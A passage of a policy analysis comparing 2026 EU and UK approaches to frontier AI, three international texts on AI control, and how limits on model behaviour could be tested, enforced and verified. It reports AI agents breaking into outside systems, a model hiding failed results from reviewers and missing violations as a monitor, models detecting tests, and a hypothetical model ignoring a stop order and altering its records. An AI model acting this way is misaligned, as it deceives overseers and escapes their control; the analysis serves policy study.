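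The pursuit of growth and doubts about whether companies could comply explain the EU's record better than American pressure does. The Commission postponed the high-risk duties, which affect European banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would instead have postponed the duties on the most capable models, most of which American companies make. It kept those duties, and by autumn 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic under them. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also added two bans, which legislators who doubted regulation in general would hardly have done. They doubted that companies could comply with the high-risk duties without finished standards, and a postponement suits that doubt better than a repeal would.

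Dependence on the United States is a stronger explanation for the UK, at least for its missing AI bill. Ministers often said they needed more evidence before acting, but the bill would have helped them get it by requiring companies to let the institute test their models. Their pursuit of growth through American investment explains the delay better than a need for more evidence does.

Dependence on Washington cannot fully explain Britain's position. Sunak chose voluntary testing in 2023, when President Biden had just ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government, so Britain was asking less of these companies than Washington was. Burnham has also contradicted Trump in public. Trump told the UN that he would resist any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance At A Crossroads*. Two months later Burnham called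 for international guardrails, which Trump had said AI did not need, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The British government has some bargaining power because its institute's budget is about eight times that of its American equivalent. But the UK has no large developer of general-purpose models, and needs American models to find weaknesses in its computer systems before attackers do. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU's stricter rules may explain some of the difference, but British users also waited for some models even though the UK has no AI act.

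Dependence can also make governments want more control. The EU is planning a Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. British technology companies fear that it will shut them out too, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. In November 2026 the EU and the UK agreed to launch a digital partnership that could cover AI security and safety. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge argued that voluntary testing would be hard to defend to the public if leading companies stopped cooperating. Narayan said in October that a state without control over the technologies it depends on leaves its people without control too. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's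 AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

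## What each government backed on frontier AI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission, which increased the pressure on governments to agree on international rules. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. On 9 November, a meeting chaired by French President Emmanuel Macron produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 30 November, Andy Burnham set out four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact, the agreement he wants from the G20 in 2027.

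European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for Control at its launch, but the UK did not. Official sources conflict on whether the UK signed the Paris Call, and none of the published lists of signatories includes the EU. The guardrails are so far only a British proposal.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call for Control is an appeal by political leaders, separate from the campaigners' Global Call for AI Red Lines. In the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and make three requests:

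- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

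"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise laws requiring tests. A company could comply by requiring tests under its own rules. Von der Leyen made no concession by signing, because the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to test them, and the Code of Practice usually requires outside testers too.

The request to UN members is more ambitious. It is the only passage in the three texts that mentions capability thresholds, and the proposed institution resembles the technical body that the Global Call's organisers want. But crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting. If the institution found that a model could copy itself to other computers, governments would still have to negotiate a response while the developer kept the model. The leaders did not say which abilities would count or who would measure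 them.

Von der Leyen and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, 22 people in all. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports counted 21 countries. Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, but France and Italy did not sign. Nor did the United States or China. Of the 19 countries in the G20, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey signed.

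The Call remained open to other leaders, but Chatham House still described the UK as absent in October. In September, Burnham had told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek one set of global principles and standards, according to *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian report from Diena.lt. He may have preferred leading an agreement to joining someone else's. The anonymous claim that ministers feared alienating the White House would also fit his choice of the G20, because the United States is a member and had no part in the Call for Control. Neither explanation has official confirmation.

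### What governments and companies promised in Paris

About 50 people joined the Paris discussions, most of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Companies made their own promises in Paris, whereas the Call for Control had made requests of them.

The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on misuse, particularly hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction, and on the dangers of growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that researchers could compare results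 across countries.

They promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but each country's authorities set or recognise those standards. In the EU, they could come from the AI Act and its Code of Practice. Britain has no authority that sets binding safety standards for frontier models, so a developer there would have little to comply with until Parliament or ministers created such standards.

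According to the Government of the Netherlands' version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves companies plenty of room to refuse a tester.

The developers' firmest promise was to have "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers work inside the lab, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The developers did not say what would oblige them to use these mechanisms. The words "within their control" also exclude a model that has copied itself to someone else's server, and probably one that users have downloaded and run themselves.

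The signatories were more cautious about models that anyone can download. Developers acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards, for example by "abliteration" (altering a model internally so that it stops refusing requests), but did not promise to prevent it.

Policy makers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The European Commission had withdrawn its own AI liability proposal the year before. The signatories also saw value in sharing information about incidents quickly and in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

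### Did the UK sign the Paris Call?

Canada's government named six countries as signatories of an international declaration on AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed the same six. The government also named ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report.

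The Dutch government's page lists nine countries as signatories, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, which are not on the other lists. It leaves out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies on those lists.

The Dutch list probably shows who attended, not necessarily who signed. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported the Élysée's list of the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch page. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham joined the call, stressed the importance of international cooperation and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. It doesn't mention a signature, which would be a strange omission if he had just signed.

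The Dutch page still deserves some weight, because the Netherlands was a signatory and published the list the next day. The text also remained open, so a government could have joined after the first announcements. Britain most likely took part on 9 November without signing, and Downing Street gave no reason in its account of the call.

The EU's absence is clearer, because the Élysée's list of participants included no official EU representative. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed as individual states. Of the six countries on the shorter list, only France had not already signed the Call for Control.

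The Paris Call's main gain was the signatures of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, so those two companies' promises on shutdown and disclosure matter more than most. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

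### Burnham's "line in the sand"

Burnham's "line in the sand" is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). That was a change from January, when Baroness Lloyd defended voluntary cooperation with developers as the best way to proceed.

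His main worry, which drew on the AI Security Institute's letter, was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He called this a "dangerous tipping point".

The Prime Minister's Office set out the four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
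- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, especially in science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

These guardrails describe a good outcome more than they set rules. Burnham did not say who would check that a model does what people want, or what would happen to the developer if it did not. The third is the most practical, because the UK already has an institute that can do the checking, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to companies. The last is partly an attempt to keep the benefits of AI in the discussion, and a government could hardly enforce public confidence.

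The list has no limit on recursive self-improvement, although Burnham stressed this danger most. The superintelligence bill his government refused to support would forbid AI systems from doing AI research with substantial autonomy. Under the guardrails, a laboratory could automate such research as long as people could still notice problems and intervene.

### The three texts compared

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | British guardrails |
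|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Testing before release, independent evaluation, shared incident reports | Common evaluations, disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Human control, openness about risks, incident reports, independent checks |
| Addressee | Companies, governments, regional organisations and UN members | Governments, researchers and developers | Mainly developers, once G20 governments agree |
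| Binding force | None: a political appeal | None: voluntary promises | None: a proposal |
| Threshold | States would meet when a model crossed one, but the text defines none | None | None |
| Power to halt | None | Developers promise to be able to stop models they control | People can "step in", but no authority may order a halt |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the Commission's President | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups; the Dutch list adds the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone | None: the UK is seeking agreement |

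All three texts include outside evaluation and incident reporting, and all are meant to keep people in control of AI. The EU and the UK could probably both accept these points.

### Does any of the texts forbid anything?

None of the texts identifies a use or capability of AI that would be unlawful. For example, they do not prohibit a model that a company finds, before release, can break out of an isolated test computer and reach the internet.

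Under the Call for Control, the company should let independent evaluators examine the model, and governments should share a report if the discovery was a serious incident. States would meet only if they had already created the new institution and the model had crossed a threshold they had set.

Under the Paris Call, the company should disclose the danger and make sure it could shut the model down. Under the British guardrails, it should inform governments and the public, let experts check its precautions and keep the ability to intervene. Under either, the company could then add safeguards and release the model. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing.

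The shutdown promise in the Paris Call comes closest to a red line in substance. A signatory that trained a model with no means of stopping it would break that promise. The Global Call's organisers want to ban any system that its operators cannot shut down immediately, but the Paris Call does not require immediate shutdown and has no penalty.

Burnham's principle is the closest to a red line in its wording. The word "always" allows no exceptions, so a literal rule would outlaw any system that people cannot control, however useful. But he did not say when control is lost. After the Hugging Face attack, one government could argue that OpenAI's agents had crossed the line because the company did not notice their escape at first, and another that control had held because people had stepped in.

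Al Bayan's later report, on the Manchester plan, describes the compact as an attempt to agree limits on acceptable risk without stopping AI development. Even such limits would go beyond what Burnham has published, since the guardrails set no limit on risk.

The texts also leave out everything the EU bans at home, although a document about frontier models would not naturally cover social scoring or emotion recognition in the workplace.

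### Criticism that the texts lack force

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, one of the three organisations behind the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Developers agreed to manage severe risks but did not agree on how much risk is too much. Libnanews noted that the Élysée gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no sanctions for breaking them. BetaKit questioned how effective they could be without the United States and China, the two countries leading AI development.

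Macron replied that all participants had made commitments on his three priorities: independent public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers responsible for their models. The declaration also said that no state, company or international organisation could manage the risks alone.

That is a fair reason to include companies, but it does not explain why they face no penalty. Many had promised at Seoul in 2024 not to develop models above risk limits they set themselves, and the 2026 incidents happened anyway. The Paris Call improves on Seoul by covering shutdown during training, and the standard format for test results could make companies easier to compare.

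Chatham House called the Call for Control "just a call to action", but thought it might show middle powers building the networks they need to work together on AI. This view of its diplomatic value seems right, because leaders who have publicly asked for testing and verification will find it harder to oppose a binding version later. Putting the same requests into their own laws would show that they mean them.

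Burnham's plan drew criticism from both Labour and the opposition. The Enikos article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who signed the Global Call, thought the four principles needed much more work. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what London wanted from the G20. One person involved in the preparations said Burnham's team was still working on the principles the weekend before he presented them.

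A senior official replied that Burnham would not make such an intervention without caring and thinking hard about the subject. Others in government described a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards, many of which experts are already discussing and which AI companies could largely police themselves. It would then seek a formal global agreement on regulation.

The plan makes sense as diplomacy because governments can agree on how to test models without agreeing on what to ban. It also gives the guardrails some of the detail they lack. But standards that companies enforce on themselves would not solve the central problem with the Seoul commitments. Only the second stage could produce a red line, and it is the stage Washington and Beijing are most likely to resist.

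Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested more specific duties than Burnham. In a November essay, he proposed laws covering risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators and the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. None of the British guardrails covers pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but that does not make the proposals wrong.

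### Global rules and American opposition

Virkkunen has argued that the world needs global rules on AI even though the United States opposes them. This goes further than the Commission's usual offer to share its experience, but it leaves unclear whether she wants bans, thresholds or a common way of testing. Von der Leyen took a more specific position by signing the Call for Control, which supports outside evaluation and at least exploring an international institution.

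Virkkunen can insist on rules despite Washington's opposition partly because the EU already has its own and can enforce them on American companies that sell in Europe. Burnham has chosen to work through the G20, which operates by consensus, so Trump, who rejects global control over AI, could block any compact, as could China.

Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But he hopes to conclude the compact at that summit, which he will host in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, so that governments could begin discussing them.

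British officials expected little progress in Miami. Enikos reports that the American hosts had planned no separate session on technology and that the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, expected at most a general speech from Burnham, with detailed talks in 2027. He said the negotiators' meetings up to March usually settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree. Britain will therefore have to turn the four guardrails into a draft within a few months.

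A senior figure familiar with the government's discussions suggested an approach close to a "coalition of the willing", the phrase the 70 parliamentarians had used in their letter. Such a group could act without Trump or Xi. It would have jurisdiction over some important developers, such as Google DeepMind in London and Mistral AI in Paris, but most frontier models come from the United States and China. To influence those, the group would have to require models sold in its members' markets to meet its standards. The EU can already do this for the models it regulates, but Britain would first need the legislation that Burnham's government has put off.

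## Whether limits on model behaviour can be defined, tested and enforced

Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always control AI. For that principle to work as a red line, lawyers would have to define a loss of control, testers would have to recognise a model close to causing one, and someone would need the power to stop its developer. Supporters of a ban think governments can solve these problems, or should act even before solving them. The EU has chosen duties it can already enforce, while the UK has spent three years gathering evidence.

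### One self-developing model under three definitions

A hypothetical laboratory in London has an unreleased model that can do about 70% of the work of building its successor unaided. The model chooses the experiments, writes the training code and judges the results, and it stops whenever its developers tell it to.

It is unclear whether this model is a superintelligence under the superintelligence bill that ControlAI drafted. The bill's definition depends on whether a system could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the authorities, and does not mention the ability to design better AI models. A prosecutor might argue that a model this good at research could also defeat the police, but would have to prove it.

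The answer is much clearer under the draft's separate ban on automated AI research. A laboratory that lets the model set its own methods without a person's approval before each main stage commits a crime that carries the same penalties as developing superintelligence. The ban is harder to apply when a researcher approves everything the model proposes, for example by signing off a list of 200 experiments in ten minutes. ControlAI's rules on dangerous skills such as hacking discount human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on research does not repeat those words, so a quick signature might keep the laboratory within the law.

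Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has not lost control of a model that still stops on command. A laboratory that has signed the Code must still assess the danger of automated AI research, but it decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Assessments under the Code also consider whether people can "reliably" shut a model down, but the Code doesn't attach a number to that word. A model that ignored one shutdown command in a thousand might look reliable in a small test, but it would fail about ten times a day at a company that sent 10,000 such commands daily.

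Legislators could avoid such words by setting a numerical threshold, for example by requiring a developer to halt once AI leads more than half of the developer's research. The imagined model would cross that threshold as soon as the laboratory used it fully, but not while it was unused.

Real companies are harder to assess against such a limit because they measure AI's role in research differently. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic would be well below a limit of half, while OpenAI would already have exceeded a limit that compared AI usage with pay. No independent auditor has checked either figure.

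A numerical limit must also leave time to react. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If legislators set a limit at four times today's task length, models would reach it in 16 months at the older rate and in less than ten at the newer one.

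Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a simpler rule, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The imagined model would clearly break this rule. But a model that can write and run a training program can already improve itself a little, so the rule, read literally, might also ban systems that companies use every day.

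*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were still split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency.

Of these rules, the ban on unapproved research would be the easiest to apply, because an inspector could check what the laboratory had done. The others depend on what a model could do, or on figures the developer produces. Before adopting any of the definitions, regulators could test it by giving the same files on ten real systems to separate teams of lawyers and engineers in London, Brussels and elsewhere, and asking which systems crossed the line. If the teams agreed on nearly every case, the wording would be precise enough for a ban. If they kept disagreeing about, say,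 what counts as approval, the drafters would know what to rewrite.

### What evaluators can and cannot establish

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The model may not have had the right tools, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back.

The AI Security Institute acknowledges in its research agenda that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities. Its specialists therefore also measure how little human help a model needs to finish a task. For the imagined model, testers could assign a small research project and record each time a person had to step in. That would show how independently the model worked on that project, but not whether it would accept human control during a much longer one.

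The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the limits of this work on 29 November 2026, and he had them publish the letter the next day. According to Faisal, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) states that there are "no known methods" of ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", The Straits Times reported. They thought that AI research without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

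The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outpace human control. They found that nobody can show that present methods will keep working, though they did not show that these methods will fail. The admission is serious because it comes from a body that has tested frontier models for three years, and ministers had long defended voluntary testing as the best way to manage those models.

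The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggest why its directors were worried. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. These misses matter because developers increasingly use AI to check the work of other AI systems, and the extra information seems to have made this model worse at checking. Faisal's short article does not explain how the institute designed the tests or how many transcripts it used, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

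GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected in 85% of runs that someone was examining it, so its good behaviour in those runs is weak evidence. It hid failures despite often having this suspicion, which is stronger evidence.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, the second edition of the scientific survey that Yoshua Bengio leads, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

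Testers' knowledge of safeguards is more certain. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of testing, after which testers could still get around every system's protections in some way. But the time they needed to find a general method of defeating a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This shows that developers can make misuse harder, but not that a model is safe from a determined group with weeks to spend, or that the same protections would restrain a model acting on its own.

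Testing a finished model may also come too late. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) reported that the guidance covers gaps that appear while companies are training and evaluating models. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents caused the harm during the evaluation itself. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) concludes that frontier AI has also exposed the limits of the United States' testing and its way of governing new risks.

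### Why poor evidence is used for a ban and against one

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody should build a model unless it can be shown to stay under control. Opponents answer that legislators cannot know what to prohibit if nobody can measure the danger, and might outlaw useful research while missing the real threat.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The report does not recommend how to resolve it. The AISI's report on its first two years of testing also makes no policy recommendations, so campaigners and ministers can each cite its results.

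Forecasts do not resolve the dispute. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of posing a species-ending risk within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anyone who accepts his estimate has an overwhelming reason to support strict limits, but it is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, so there is no test result to persuade those who doubt it.

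Evidence about particular abilities has improved more. The Substack essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules relied heavily on hypothetical future systems, and that such systems now exist. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown security weaknesses. This is a good argument for the legal duties the essay proposes for developers of such models. It supports a ban on superintelligence less directly, because finding flaws in software is different from escaping human control.

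The two sides also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Parliament could repeal an unnecessary ban, but British laboratories that fell behind foreign rivals during the ban might never catch up.

Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. An independent team could prepare ten models and train four of them to have a hidden ability, such as copying themselves when they detect no monitoring. Testers who did not know which four had it would examine all ten. If they found all four and raised no false alarms, a regulator could reasonably rely on their verdicts. If they found only two, passing their tests would be very weak evidence that a model lacked the ability. Evaluators could also publish predictions about each new model before its release, sealed where secrecy requires it, and later compare them with the model's behaviour.

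### What each body could do on the day a test went badly

Suppose testers give the London laboratory's model a long research task in an isolated environment and then tell it to stop, but it carries on and alters its records to hide this.

If the AI Security Institute ran the test, it could recommend a delay, but the company could ignore the advice. In October the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and hoped to develop good practice with them, which might later become formal technical standards. The government is spending another £500 million on cyber defence, frontier AI testing and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This funding will not oblige companies to act on test results.

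Publishing a bad result would put pressure on the company, but the institute might then lose access to the company's next model. Anthropic has already withheld one. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about this in the Commons, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, AJ Bell reported. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack, and how confident it was in developers' own testing before release.

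The EU's AI Office might not learn of a bad test result immediately. Providers must report serious incidents, but a bad result in a provider's own laboratory is not necessarily one, so the Office might first read about it in the provider's safety report. If the Office had run the test itself, the Commission could ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider if it refused. The provider's procedural rights under the AI Act normally include at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can shorten that period in an urgent case.

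The table compares the two bodies with the powers ministers would have under ControlAI's draft bill, which is not law.

| | AI Security Institute | AI Office and Commission | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Needs the developer's consent | Can demand it | Inspectors could demand it |
| Release to customers | Can advise a delay | Can ask for restrictions or withdrawal | Ministers could order a halt |
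| Use inside the laboratory | Can advise against it | Disputed | Ministers could order a halt |
| Time for the developer to respond | Not applicable | Usually at least ten working days | None specified |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |

Under the draft, an emergency order would have to state the evidence behind it, and ministers would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. They could extend the order beyond six months only after reviewing the case and giving Parliament their reasons. The only standard the draft sets for the evidence is a reasonable belief, so a court might have to decide whether a single bad test could justify shutting down a laboratory's main project.

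The institute is more likely than the AI Office to see a problem before release, because developers have often given it early access, but it cannot make them respond. The Office has stronger powers, but they work best once a model is on the market. That would be a serious limitation for the imagined model, because its developer might never sell it and would then have nothing to withdraw. In the interviews described above, 17 of the 25 AI researchers expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced research abilities for internal use.

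If a test went badly, the developer would therefore probably be the first to decide what to do, in either the EU or the UK. Companies do sometimes pause development. On 30 November Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic chose the length of that delay itself. A government with the necessary powers can act faster, as the US government did in June when it reportedly gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to restrict two models.

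Records and real cases could show how much legal powers matter. The AISI could publish how often it has recommended a delay or a major repair, and how often the company agreed, without naming models or weaknesses. Consent would look like a reasonable substitute for law if companies almost always complied, but not if they often refused when delay was expensive. In the EU, a decision against OpenAI or Anthropic that survived a court challenge would show whether the Commission's powers cover a model still in testing. A joint drill with a willing developer would show how many hours pass between a bad result and the shutdown of every copy, which neither the AISI's records nor a court case could show.

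### How one state could verify another's compliance

An international red line is also difficult because governments would have to trust tests carried out in other countries. ControlAI's draft would require British negotiators to seek inspection arrangements that give "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance", but leaves the method to be settled in the treaty.

Suppose the Manchester Compact banned AI research that no person had approved, and France wanted to check whether a London laboratory was complying. French officials could start with the laboratory's computing power. Training a frontier model takes large data centres of specialised chips, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Under the draft, large British suppliers of computing power would have to report their total capacity and each major customer's share. Inspectors could compare those figures with the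 laboratory's own list of training runs and ask about any unexplained gap.

They would then need to examine the work itself. They could read the records of who approved each stage, interview staff in private and test the model in a secure room. To confirm that they had the right model, they could compare its cryptographic fingerprint with that of the version the laboratory uses. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Whistleblowers could report anything missing from the records, and the draft would give them anonymous channels and protection from prosecution.

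Several verification steps remain unproven. Matching fingerprints would show that two files are identical, but not that the laboratory has no other, undeclared model. Checks on computing power should catch a very large secret training run, but might miss small experiments that improve a model's design. Staff could also sign approvals without reading them, or let the model write them. A limit on computing power would therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on behaviour.

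The checks are harder because both sides have something to keep secret. The laboratory would not want a foreign government to copy its model, and the inspectors would not want developers to learn the tests and train models to pass them. Under ControlAI's draft, British inspectors could forbid a company to keep details of a test, and the government could disclose only general conclusions. That would protect the tests, but France would have to trust Britain's account of the results.

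The international network of AI institutes has run joint tests, which show that friendly governments can compare results on the same model, but not that rivals could. Beijing might suspect American inspectors of trying to steal a model, and Washington might suspect China of showing its inspectors a harmless substitute. Even inspectors with full access would face the problem in the AISI's letter, which is that nobody can yet guarantee how a more capable model will behave.

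Two governments could test a verification system before relying on it. One government would run a data centre with a planted violation, such as an undeclared training run or a model working without approval, and the other would send inspectors to find the violation without copying the model. Britain and France could run the first trial to see whether the methods work. Only a similar trial involving the United States and China would show whether the states that host most frontier developers would let each other's inspectors in.
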